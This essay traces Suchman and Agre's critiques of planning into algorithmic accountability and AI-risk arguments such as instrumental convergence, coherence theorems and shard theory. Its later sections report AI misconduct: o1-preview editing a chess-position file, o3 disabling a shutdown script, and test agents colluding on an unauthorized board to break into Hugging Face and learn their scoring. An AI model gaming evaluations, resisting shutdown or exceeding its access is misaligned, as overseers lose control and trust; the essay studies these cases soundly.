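On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said that more than 160 people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, which still identified the school as part of a neighbouring military base. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces in the region, said they were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data in seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

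If that finding is correct, the strike accurately hit a misidentified target. The reported cause was an old record, not a decision by an AI system. Software that compared such records with recent satellite images might have caught the mistake, as Work would hope, but software that accepted the record without checking it would only have passed the mistake on faster.

The UN talks that Suchman addressed have since become more formal. In 2023 the parties to the convention asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to what Suchman had asked for. The group held further sessions in March 2026 and from late August to early September 2026. Agreement is difficult because the convention works by consensus, so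 a single state can block it.

The draft covers weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. Lavender, as Abraham described it, and Maven both leave the decision to attack to a person, so a treaty based on the draft would not cover them. Suchman warned in 2016 that human control means little unless the person has time to assess the situation. A rule that addressed her warning would have to apply whether or not the weapon counts as autonomous, and specify how much time the person must have and what they must be able to check.

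## From situated action to algorithmic accountability

Suchman's argument about weapons centered on who decides what counts as a civilian. In the early 1990s, she had asked a similar question about office software, where the disputed categories were requests and promises. Researchers on algorithmic accountability, who study how to hold organizations responsible for automated decisions, now ask it about scores used to help decide who gets a loan or stays in jail. Some of them learned from Suchman and Agre, while others came to similar views through law, statistics or other branches of sociology.

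### Labelling a promise

*A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) described The Coordinator, a messaging program sold by Flores's company. With ordinary email, the reader has to work out whether "Could you look at the budget?" is a question or an instruction. A user of The Coordinator chose a label such as "request" or "promise" from a menu, typed the message, and entered how it related in time to earlier and expected messages. The program kept track of the resulting commitments and warned of possible breakdowns.

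In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, a paper for a conference on computer-supported cooperative work (the study of how groups use computers to work together), Suchman (1993) attacked the labels for speakers' intentions. Her objection came partly from conversation analysis. The listener's response partly determines what a remark counts as, so a speaker may have no settled intention to label. For example, a question about a budget might become a request only when the other person offers to do the work.

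Suchman's main objection to The Coordinator concerned control. She argued that it replaced the words employees already used with categories from outside, and kept a record that others could hold against them. She borrowed an example from Harvey Sacks, who had asked why some young drivers called themselves hotrodders. Adults had classed them as teenagers, but they decided for themselves who counted as a hotrodder and how one should behave. Suchman compared systems like The Coordinator to a bookkeeper's ledger and called them "technologies of accountability", which make employees account for themselves to whoever reads the record. Algorithmic accountability instead requires organizations to answer to the people their systems sort.

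When her paper appeared in a journal, Winograd (1994) replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* that the ledger was a good comparison. His grandfather had run a small business out of his pocket, putting in what customers paid and taking out what he spent. This stopped working as the business grew and the tax authorities wanted records. Businesses could not deal with one another if each invented its own accounting, and Winograd thought large organizations needed shared categories for commitments for the same reason. He added that programmers only know how to build programs with fixed categories, so they should ask which purposes such programs suit.

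He also conceded that explicit labels had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that the people who do the work must help to describe it, and that it is dangerous to believe any description captures everything meaningful to them.

The journal then published twelve commentaries, and Suchman (1995) responded to them and to Winograd in *Speech Acts and Voices*. She accepted that categories can be useful, but opposed designers who impose them on other people to improve those people. One commentator, Curtis, wanted to judge such programs mainly on performance. Suchman replied that somebody first has to define good performance, and that members of an organization often want different things.

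Another commentator, Harper, complained that she had not studied anyone using The Coordinator. She answered that designers' published claims are open to criticism too. Her answer is fair, but it leaves her claim about control untested, and in the field reports she had cited in 1993, users ignored parts of the program and adapted others. Winograd's evidence was also limited because it came from his own side's experience with customers.

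### Capture

In her 1993 paper, Suchman cited Agre on how such programs turn familiar words into technical terms. Agre built a theory of privacy on this kind of change in *Surveillance and capture* (1994). People usually picture a threat to privacy as surveillance, with Big Brother or the secret police watching them. Agre contrasted this with capture, in which designers reorganize an activity so that a computer can track it. Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divided the process into five stages, with a library as one of his examples:

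1. Analysis: an analyst reduces the activity to a few things and actions. The library has patrons and books, and the actions include borrowing a book, returning it and declaring it missing.
2. Articulation: the analyst writes a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences of actions the library allows. Nobody can return a book that is not on loan, for example.
3. Imposition: the library makes people follow the grammar. An alarm and a guard at the door stop anyone from leaving with a book they have not checked out.
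4. Instrumentation: staff put bar codes on the books and scan them at every loan.
5. Elaboration: as the records accumulate, people find other uses for them, such as giving advice, marketing, evaluating performance or surveillance.

Capture therefore changes the activity as well as recording it. Two friends can still pass a library book between them, but the record shows one borrower, who has to pay if the other loses the book. Capture also affects people who never sit at a computer. In his July 1994 newsletter (Elon University keeps an excerpt), Agre mentioned trucking companies that tracked their vehicles by wireless and warehouses that tracked materials by bar code. He thought such schemes could do both good and harm.

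Agre thought capture was hard for designers to avoid. A device that helps people run meetings needs to detect when the meeting has begun, but the participants settle this among themselves as the small talk dies down. Designers can limit the device to facts such as the temperature and activities that software already records, make participants follow a strict procedure, or have the device infer this and sometimes be wrong. Agre called all these options unpalatable. A system that imposes more structure can do more but makes more work for its users.

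Agre relied on Suchman's 1987 book for the point about meetings, and Suchman cited his *Surveillance and Capture* in her 1995 reply.

### Located accountabilities

Suchman also wanted designers to be open about their own point of view. She thought Winograd wrote from a manager's perspective without acknowledging it, as though everyone in an organization shared it. Her idea of located accountabilities, which owes much to Haraway, requires designers to recognize that they see an organization from one position. Suchman also applied this to herself. Her job at a prestigious research centre gave her some opportunities and denied her others, and in 1995 she was looking for ways to work with unions that represented office staff.

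In *Openings*, Suchman (2018) recalls that she and her colleagues at Xerox designed systems with the people who would use them, as part of an international network of computer scientists who favoured this approach. She found the work fruitful, but came to think that designers systematically left politics out of consideration. She left for Lancaster University in 2000. The AI Now Institute's *Lucy Suchman* page lists her as a faculty advisor to the institute, which studies the social effects of AI and published a piece of hers on national security in 2021. This connects her with researchers on algorithmic accountability, but does not show how far she influenced them.

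Agre's proposal for a critical technical practice spread mainly through research on human-computer interaction (HCI), where it became known early on as reflective HCI. According to *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, researchers have since used it to look for breakdowns in programs that classify emotions and to propose anti-racist and decolonial approaches to computing.

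The same paper applies the method to three products, including Clue, an app that predicts menstrual cycles, and the Oura ring, which classifies the wearer's state of well-being. Researchers used the products in daily life, noted where they broke down, and looked for assumptions in the models that could explain the trouble. One assumption was that healthy bodies are regular, and the paper suggests starting from irregular cycles instead. This follows Agre's advice to look for the practical trouble that a mistaken idea should cause. A few researchers can find an assumption this way but cannot tell how many users it affects, and nobody has yet shown that the suggested models would predict better.

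### Five traps in a risk score

By the late 2010s many computer scientists were looking for algorithms that satisfied a mathematical definition of fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues objected that such definitions cover only a program's inputs and outputs. Whether a decision is fair also depends on the people, organizations and practices around the program, which together with it form a "sociotechnical" system. The paper describes five traps for designers who leave out the rest of that system. Pretrial risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released, illustrate all five.

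Designers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. A risk score, for example, is only part of a system in which a judge decides whom to release. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider risk scores in 2011. She found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits, which testing the score alone could not have shown.

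The portability trap is reusing a program in a setting that differs from the one it was made for. A score based on one county's records may mislead judges in another county, where the police arrest people for different things.

The formalism trap is to expect mathematics to settle what "fair" means. ProPublica, a news organization, reported in 2016 that a commercial score used in Florida wrongly marked Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. The company replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose the police later rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another:

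| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the police later rearrest | 500 | 200 |
| People the score marks as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Marked people whom the police rearrest | 300 (60% of those marked) | 120 (60% of those marked) |
| Marked people whom the police do not rearrest | 200 | 80 |
| Share wrongly marked, out of everyone not rearrested | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but people in group A who are not rearrested are four times as likely to get one. When rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score cannot give both groups the same error rates and also mean the same thing for each. Someone has to choose which measure matters, and defendants and judges may choose differently. The score also depends on capture in Agre's sense, because "rearrest" records what the police did and omits offences for which they arrested nobody.

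The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour once they have the technology. A judge who would otherwise have released a defendant may hesitate if a high risk score is on file, in case something goes wrong and a reporter finds the score.

The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer must involve technology. If defendants miss court because they have no childcare or no way to get there, a court can help with those problems without predicting who will be absent.

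The formalism trap resembles Suchman's earlier argument to Curtis that any measure of performance involves a choice about whose aims count. But Selbst and colleagues draw mainly on other sociologists of technology to explain how to avoid the traps. John Law described engineers as assembling people and organizations as well as machines. Madeleine Akrich argued that designers write into a product a "script" of assumptions about who will use it and how. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied how different groups disagree about what a new device is for until one understanding prevails. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the five traps came from Suchman's work.

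### Moral crumple zones

Elish, an anthropologist, has a more direct connection with Suchman because she cites Suchman's work on how people and machines share agency. She was a researcher at Data & Society, the New York institute that boyd founded, where Selbst also worked. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares the person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This person had little control over the system but protects its reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

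One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had misunderstood the situation partly because of this light.

A self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software failed to work out that she was a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's own emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was not blameless, since federal investigators had found that she was looking at her phone. Applying Elish's term to a case like this requires evidence of how much the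 operator could have done, not just evidence that the operator took the blame.

### Responsible AI and safety tests

Many companies and public bodies have adopted principles for responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency, but researchers often report a gap between these principles and what developers do. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question whether "gap" is the right word. Citing Suchman's view that action is more than carrying out a plan, they argue that developers also work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data and users.

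Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking. They found that an investigator, a charity and a company checking its suppliers may each recognize different problems as ethical ones. Indifference is unlikely to explain these differences, because all 14 people wanted to prevent exploitation. Some of the systems search online advertisements for signs of trafficking. But features of escort advertisements that developers treat as warning signs also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work, and proposed signs of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. Choosing an indicator, which looks like a technical decision, therefore also determines who may come under suspicion.

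Interviews are better suited to studying how people justify their decisions than how they made them. Suchman herself had argued that accounts given afterwards tend to leave out the improvising. Eleven of the 14 participants also came through professional connections or referrals from other interviewees. A researcher who sat in on design meetings could check whether the same concerns arose there and what became of them.

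The sociotechnical view has also shaped how AI systems are tested for safety. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended testing at three levels. For false medical information, a tester would first measure how often the model produces it, then whether people who use the model believe it, and finally whether it affects public health or trust in doctors. They found that most existing tests stopped at the first level. The paper cites Selbst and colleagues for the idea that AI systems are sociotechnical, and draws on safety engineering, where Nancy Leveson had long argued that accidents arise from interactions between a system's parts. Effects on society are the hardest to test because they may take years to appear and have many causes besides the AI system.

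### Other origins, and help for designers

Much of algorithmic accountability would exist without Suchman or Agre. The word "sociotechnical" comes from the Tavistock Institute in London, whose researchers Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth reported in 1951 how new machinery had broken up self-managing teams of coal miners. Statisticians debated definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. The idea that a neutral-looking rule can discriminate comes from American employment law. Researchers who audit algorithms adapted a test for housing discrimination in which matched applicants of different races ask about the same flat. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum drew on design and philosophy to analyse bias in computer systems in 1996. Suchman and Agre's influence is clearest in research on human-computer interaction and in work on who is blamed when automated systems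 fail.

Designers have long complained that this kind of criticism identifies problems without showing them what to build. In the 1995 exchange, Grudin and Grinter contrasted ethnography, which describes how people work, with design, which prescribes how they should. Suchman replied that she had stopped choosing between the two and now did both with her colleagues. The migraine project in Pittsburgh supports her position, because Forsythe and the other fieldworkers changed which questions the program answered. Agre's account of capture also helps designers by setting out their options and the drawbacks of each.

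The complaint is stronger against general lists of traps. A designer who accepts the warning about the framing trap knows that the analysis should include the judge, but not how to predict what the judge will do. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend ways to get affected communities' knowledge to designers, which leaves open what to do when those communities disagree. Researchers could test whether such advice helps by giving it to some design teams and not others, then comparing the systems they build.

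Looking beyond prediction can lead to a better design. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported on people in New York City who had received a summons for a minor offence. A clearer summons form reduced missed court dates by 13 per cent, and text-message reminders reduced them by 21 per cent. The researchers arrived at these changes through behavioural science, so their results support the advice behind the solutionism trap but not the claim that designers need the list of traps to find such solutions.

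## Whether arguments about dangerous AI need an ideal agent

Algorithmic accountability researchers mostly study harm from systems that organizations already use. Some AI safety researchers worry more about a future system that pursues its own ends against people's wishes. Their best-known argument relies on an agent that always chooses the action that best serves its goals, like the ideal agent of decision theory. If no real agent behaves this way, critics of the planning model may have an answer to it.

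### What almost any goal requires

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody took steps to prevent it. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that even a chess robot could do harm. He argued that it would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off, and that it would break into other computers and copy itself.

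The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the argument more carefully. Together the two papers make the following case:

1. An advanced AI has goals and takes the actions it expects to achieve them.
2. High intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an AI's goals need not include human welfare.
3. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, reasons better, has better technology and controls more resources.
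4. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognize this and act on it.
5. People can switch the agent off, and they use resources that it could use.
6. Therefore a powerful agent with almost any goal will often have a reason to act against people, unless its designers prevent this.

Bostrom calls step 2 the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a very intelligent agent could devote itself to counting grains of sand. Steps 3 and 4 make up instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate goals.

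Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, and it might not acquire resources that aren't worth the effort or that rivals already control. But he thinks even a modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. An agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was built to make could keep acquiring equipment to check that there really are 32. This example does need an ideal agent, because each check adds almost nothing to the chance of success, and an agent that stopped when it was fairly sure would have no reason to acquire more equipment.

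### A traveller who pays to go in circles

Omohundro also tried to show that advanced AI systems would become ideal agents. He used a coherence argument, which holds that an agent that cannot be exploited must act as if it maximized expected utility. In his example, a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose the traveller starts in Chicago with $300 and will pay a $10 fare to reach a city they prefer.

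| Trip | Why the traveller pays | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago to New York | Prefers New York to Chicago | $290 |
| New York to Memphis | Prefers Memphis to New York | $280 |
| Memphis to Chicago | Prefers Chicago to Memphis | $270 |

The traveller is back in Chicago, $30 poorer, and has the same reason to set off again. After ten rounds, the traveller has no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign Memphis a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis.

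Omohundro thought that economic competition and evolution remove only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting. He thought a self-improving AI could look for all its weaknesses and remove them, if doing so did not take too many resources. Bostrom was more cautious about a similar argument concerning beliefs. An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it has little reason to correct them if it does not expect to meet one.

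### Preferences with gaps

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when both are combined with the same chance of some third outcome.
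- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this theorem is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent behaves. Thornley focused on completeness because the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions assume it.

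Suppose somebody has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference once the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. They might then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar and gaining nothing.

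They can avoid this loss without filling the gap in their preferences. Thornley proposes a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, they refuse the egg alone once they have given up the egg and the dollar. This doesn't go against their preferences, since they never preferred the egg to the album.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and has not ruled out other ways to establish it. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could often do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to filling some of the gaps. Thornley has shown that an agent can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences, but the agent may still find it worthwhile to complete them.

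An agent with preferential gaps can also be dangerous, because it may still have a definite preference for its own survival. Thornley has proposed to use such gaps by training agents to have no preference between being switched off early and being switched off late. Such an agent would have no reason to spend resources on changing when it is switched off. If Omohundro's argument worked, an advanced agent could not keep this lack of preference.

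### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018. Even if advanced AI systems must act as if they maximized expected utility, this tells us almost nothing about what they will do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Given a complete record h of events so far, one such function is

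U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action the agent would take after h, and 0 otherwise.

An early Roomba perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it does and 0 to anything else. When it hits a chair and turns, it gets 1, and it would have got 0 for stopping. But it has no reason to resist somebody who picks it up, because the function only describes its behavior and the Roomba is not trying to collect points. A machine that did try to collect as many of these points as possible might well resist, because it could collect more if it kept running.

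The traveller can escape the money pump in the same way. Going in circles is a loss for a traveller who cares only about which city they are in and how much money they have, but not for one who enjoys the round trip. Coherence arguments rule out particular behaviour only if something else limits what the agent can value.

Shah's objection resembles Agre's complaint that "planning" meant both a particular kind of program and any behaviour that looked orderly. "Maximizing utility" also has a broad sense, which covers any behaviour, and a narrow one, in which an agent compares future outcomes and acts to bring about the best. The danger comes from agents that maximize utility in the narrow sense, which the theorem doesn't address. But Agre was defending critics whom AI researchers had misunderstood, while Shah was worried that safety researchers thought the mathematics proved more than it did.

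In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied that coherence arguments still matter because they describe a pressure toward goal-directed behavior. An agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to remove the conflicts, which will tend to make it pursue particular outcomes more consistently. AI Impacts adds that the pressure acts only on things that have preferences.

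Defenders of the original argument also point out that developers train a model by rewarding it for winning a game or fixing a bug, so a model that wastes moves going in circles gets a lower score. This is a better reply to Shah than any theorem, but it depends on how developers train their systems. Shah himself thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI.

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Shah and colleagues took another approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the value of each outcome is drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice for three-quarters of possible goals. The result supports instrumental convergence for perfect agents with random goals.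 Trained networks are not perfect and their goals are not random, and Turner has since criticized people who use the result to predict how such networks will behave.

### Improvisers with an objective

Someone who accepts the critique of the planning model could deny that plans determine what an agent does, that an agent's goals are settled in advance, or that intelligence can be separated from its surroundings. Each denial affects a different part of the argument about dangerous AI.

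The argument that AI could be dangerous still stands if plans do not determine actions. Omohundro said that he did not care what architecture a system had, and Bostrom expected to predict an agent's intermediate ends but not its specific actions. An agent that improvises may still pursue an objective. Suchman's navigator from Truk had an objective but no planned course, and the program Pengi attacked bees in a video game without a stored plan.

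An agent that improvises may even be harder to stop than one that follows a fixed plan. Closing a network connection stops a program whose plan depends on it, but an agent that decides what to do as it goes may look for another way. Language-model agents also often depart from the plans they write, so someone who approves an agent's plan cannot assume they have approved everything it will do.

### Goals that take shape along the way

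Dreyfus thought that people often discover what they wanted only when they get it. If an AI's goals took shape in this way, it would have no finished goal to protect from change. Bostrom accepts that people let their goals drift. Someone who decides to have a child, for example, may not yet value the child for its own sake but expect to later. An agent whose goals formed or drifted like this would be less likely to pursue one end for years regardless of what happened.

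An agent whose goals are not settled in advance might still want resources. A person who doesn't know what they will want next year has a good reason to save money and keep their options open. A short-lived goal can also cause harm, since an agent working on a two-day task can break into a computer on the first day. Denying that goals are settled in advance therefore does more to weaken the prediction that an AI will pursue one end over a long period than the prediction that it will go too far in pursuing its current task.

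### Intelligence and its surroundings

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project in Utrecht, objects that a program's goals have meaning only within the space it searches. A chess program searches through board positions, none of which includes a person about to unplug the machine. This is a good answer to Omohundro's example if the robot is a conventional chess program, since such programs have become superhuman at chess without stealing computers.

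This answer is weaker for language-model agents, which can use a whole computer. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told several such agents to beat a strong chess program. Nobody had limited the search of OpenAI's o1-preview to legal moves, and the model sometimes altered the file that stored the position instead of playing on.

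François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, gave the objection a more general form in an essay of November 2017. He argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, uses its greater intelligence to improve itself further, and soon far surpasses people. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that "intelligence is situational". In Chollet's view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and their culture. He thought that people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do, so a better brain alone would achieve little. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he traces the idea of an explosion to an unstated definition of intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation.

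Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist. Science is one, since it produces tools that help scientists do more science. He thought it had advanced at a roughly steady rate even as the number of scientists grew exponentially, because each advance makes the next one harder and coordinating more people takes more effort.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that a mind needs suitable surroundings but argued that the brain matters too, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not become a scientist. He also argued that one kind of brain can cope with a vast range of problems, since people reached the Moon with brains that evolved long before rockets existed. Finally, he pointed out that natural selection had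 not needed exponentially more effort to turn an ape's brain into a human one.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans shows that a difference between brains can matter enormously in the same surroundings. It doesn't show that going beyond the human brain would matter as much, because a better scientist would still have to wait for experiments. Chollet's comparison with science has the opposite weakness, since scientists cannot redesign or copy their own brains. He later designed the ARC tests, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against a literal reading of his claim that there is no general intelligence, but they do not settle how fast AI can improve itself. Better evidence would come from observing whether AI research keeps accelerating as AI systems do more of it, or whether experiments and the supply of computers hold it back.

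Instrumental convergence does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because an agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off without being far cleverer than people. If Chollet is right, the argument that AI is dangerous no longer shows that an intelligent agent would become powerful. The harm an agent could do would then depend largely on what people had connected it to.

### Power and ordinary controls

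David Chapman, who built Pengi with Agre, took this view of power in his online book *Better without AI* (2023). He thinks that people who worry about AI focus too much on minds, agency and superintelligence, and should ask instead how an AI system could get the power to do great harm. He argues that the systems that choose what people see on social media are already damaging politics and culture, although they have no plan to do so and are clearly not minds. He recommends making computers more secure and ending the mass collection of personal data, because both would reduce the power available to such systems.

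The evidence for harm from social media is mixed. In a 2023 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant effect on political polarization. But everyone else kept the usual feeds, so the experiment could not show what would happen if a whole country switched to chronological feeds. Chapman's advice doesn't depend on the result, since better security would also protect people from the kind of agent Omohundro described.

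Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also distinguish intelligence from power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adapt. They doubt that an AI asked for paperclips would turn the world into them, because an agent that interpreted instructions so badly would fail at small tasks first, and nobody would trust it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on familiar controls, such as audits, monitoring and giving a system only the access it needs.

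Their reply is strongest for agents whose faults show up early. An agent that did well on small tasks but behaved differently when it had more freedom could pass every stage. The reply also depends on organizations waiting until a system has proved reliable before they give it access, but competition may make them hurry.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them,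 rather than stealing the answers.

The agents pursued an intermediate goal that nobody had given them, much as instrumental convergence predicts. They did not have to be ideal agents to do so, and METR did not find that they shared a distant final goal. The incident also supports the reply to Shah about training, since information about scoring is useful to agents trained to score well.

The incident is weaker evidence for a general tendency to seek power. OpenAI had set the agents a task that involved attacking computers, so they were already looking for weaknesses. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack. Some may have recognized that it was wrong, while others may never have seen the messages about it. The outcome fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harm depends on access, but it also shows that a leading AI company could fail to keep its agents isolated.

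Experiments on self-preservation are harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research warned several models that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the script, even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models complied. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. An agent that removes an obstacle to its task can therefore look as though it is protecting itself. Either kind of agent may resist being switched off, but clearer instructions would not be enough to stop one that valued its own survival.

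Other research suggests that models often fail without pursuing anything consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, compared a model's errors when it attempted the same task several times. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal should make much the same error each time. In the experiments, the longer models reasoned and acted, the more their errors varied between attempts. This is evidence against treating a model that fails at a long task as an ideal agent with the wrong goal. But an average over many tasks can hide a few in which a model persistently does the same harmful thing.

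### Harm without a single agent

Many arguments about dangerous AI do not assume an ideal agent. For example, a language model with no aims of its own may help somebody break into a hospital's computers. Arguments from misuse require only that the model be useful to such a person and that its safeguards fail.

Critiques of the planning model are also relevant to misuse. If Suchman and Dreyfus are right about instructions and skill, a written procedure may be of little use to a novice who has never worked in a laboratory. This is a reason to test what people can do with a model's help instead of counting the model's correct answers. The argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where an agent can carry out the steps itself.

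Harm can also come from interactions among many systems. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. None of them was designed to cause a crash. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), divide such failures into three kinds: agents fail to coordinate, they come into conflict, or they cooperate against people's interests. The message board in the Hugging Face incident is an example of the third kind.

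Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems took over most of these roles, those institutions might gradually stop serving people, even if every system did what its owner asked. This argument is closer to Suchman's view, that what people can do depends on the arrangements they are part of, than to Omohundro's chess robot. It is hard to test in advance, because voters and courts can change how institutions behave, and nobody has seen an economy that hardly needs people.

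## Whether learned values depend on context

Shard theory tries to explain how a trained agent comes to have goals, which the argument about ideal agents takes as given. Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain human values, and they and others have since applied it to AI. They argued that learning from rewards produces many separate influences on decisions, which they called shards, each active only in some contexts, rather than one goal behind everything the agent does. A system like this might pursue a harmful aim in one setting and ignore it in another.

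### How a baby comes to value juice

Turner was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of the work, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles at them. The smile triggers a reward in the person's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Pope and Turner's main example was a baby who learns to like juice:

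1. The baby's brain produces a reward signal when the baby tastes sugar. Genes can set up this response, but they cannot specify what a juice pouch looks like.
2. The baby happens to grab a pouch and gets some juice.
3. The reward strengthens whatever computation was active just before, such as "if there is a pouch in front of me, reach for it".
4. That computation was active because the baby saw a pouch, so the new tendency mainly affects what the baby does when it sees one.
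5. As the baby learns more about the world, rewards strengthen related tendencies, such as turning round when the pouch is behind it. Together these tendencies make up a juice shard.
6. Other rewards build other shards, for example for company. When several are active, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely.

Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, but a shard need not be a small agent with wishes of its own.

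A simple learning rule shows how a reward can strengthen a tendency in one context only. Imagine a program that keeps a score for "reach" and a score for "do nothing" in each context, and converts the scores into probabilities with the exponential softmax formula. When the program reaches and receives a reward r, the score for reaching in that context rises by r × (1 − p), where p is the probability of reaching before the reward, and the score for doing nothing falls by the same amount. If the two scores start equal, p is 0.5. One reward of 1 raises it to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.82. The scores for other contexts stay the same. A neural network doesn't keep separate scores for each context, so what it learns in one carries over to others that it processes similarly.

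In this rule, the reward only determines how much the scores change. The program has no representation of the reward and does not aim at it. Turner made this point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers, say, getting the reward to eating pizza when it can have only one. He argued that training does not normally produce such agents, but later limited the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly and do not learn a model of the world for planning.

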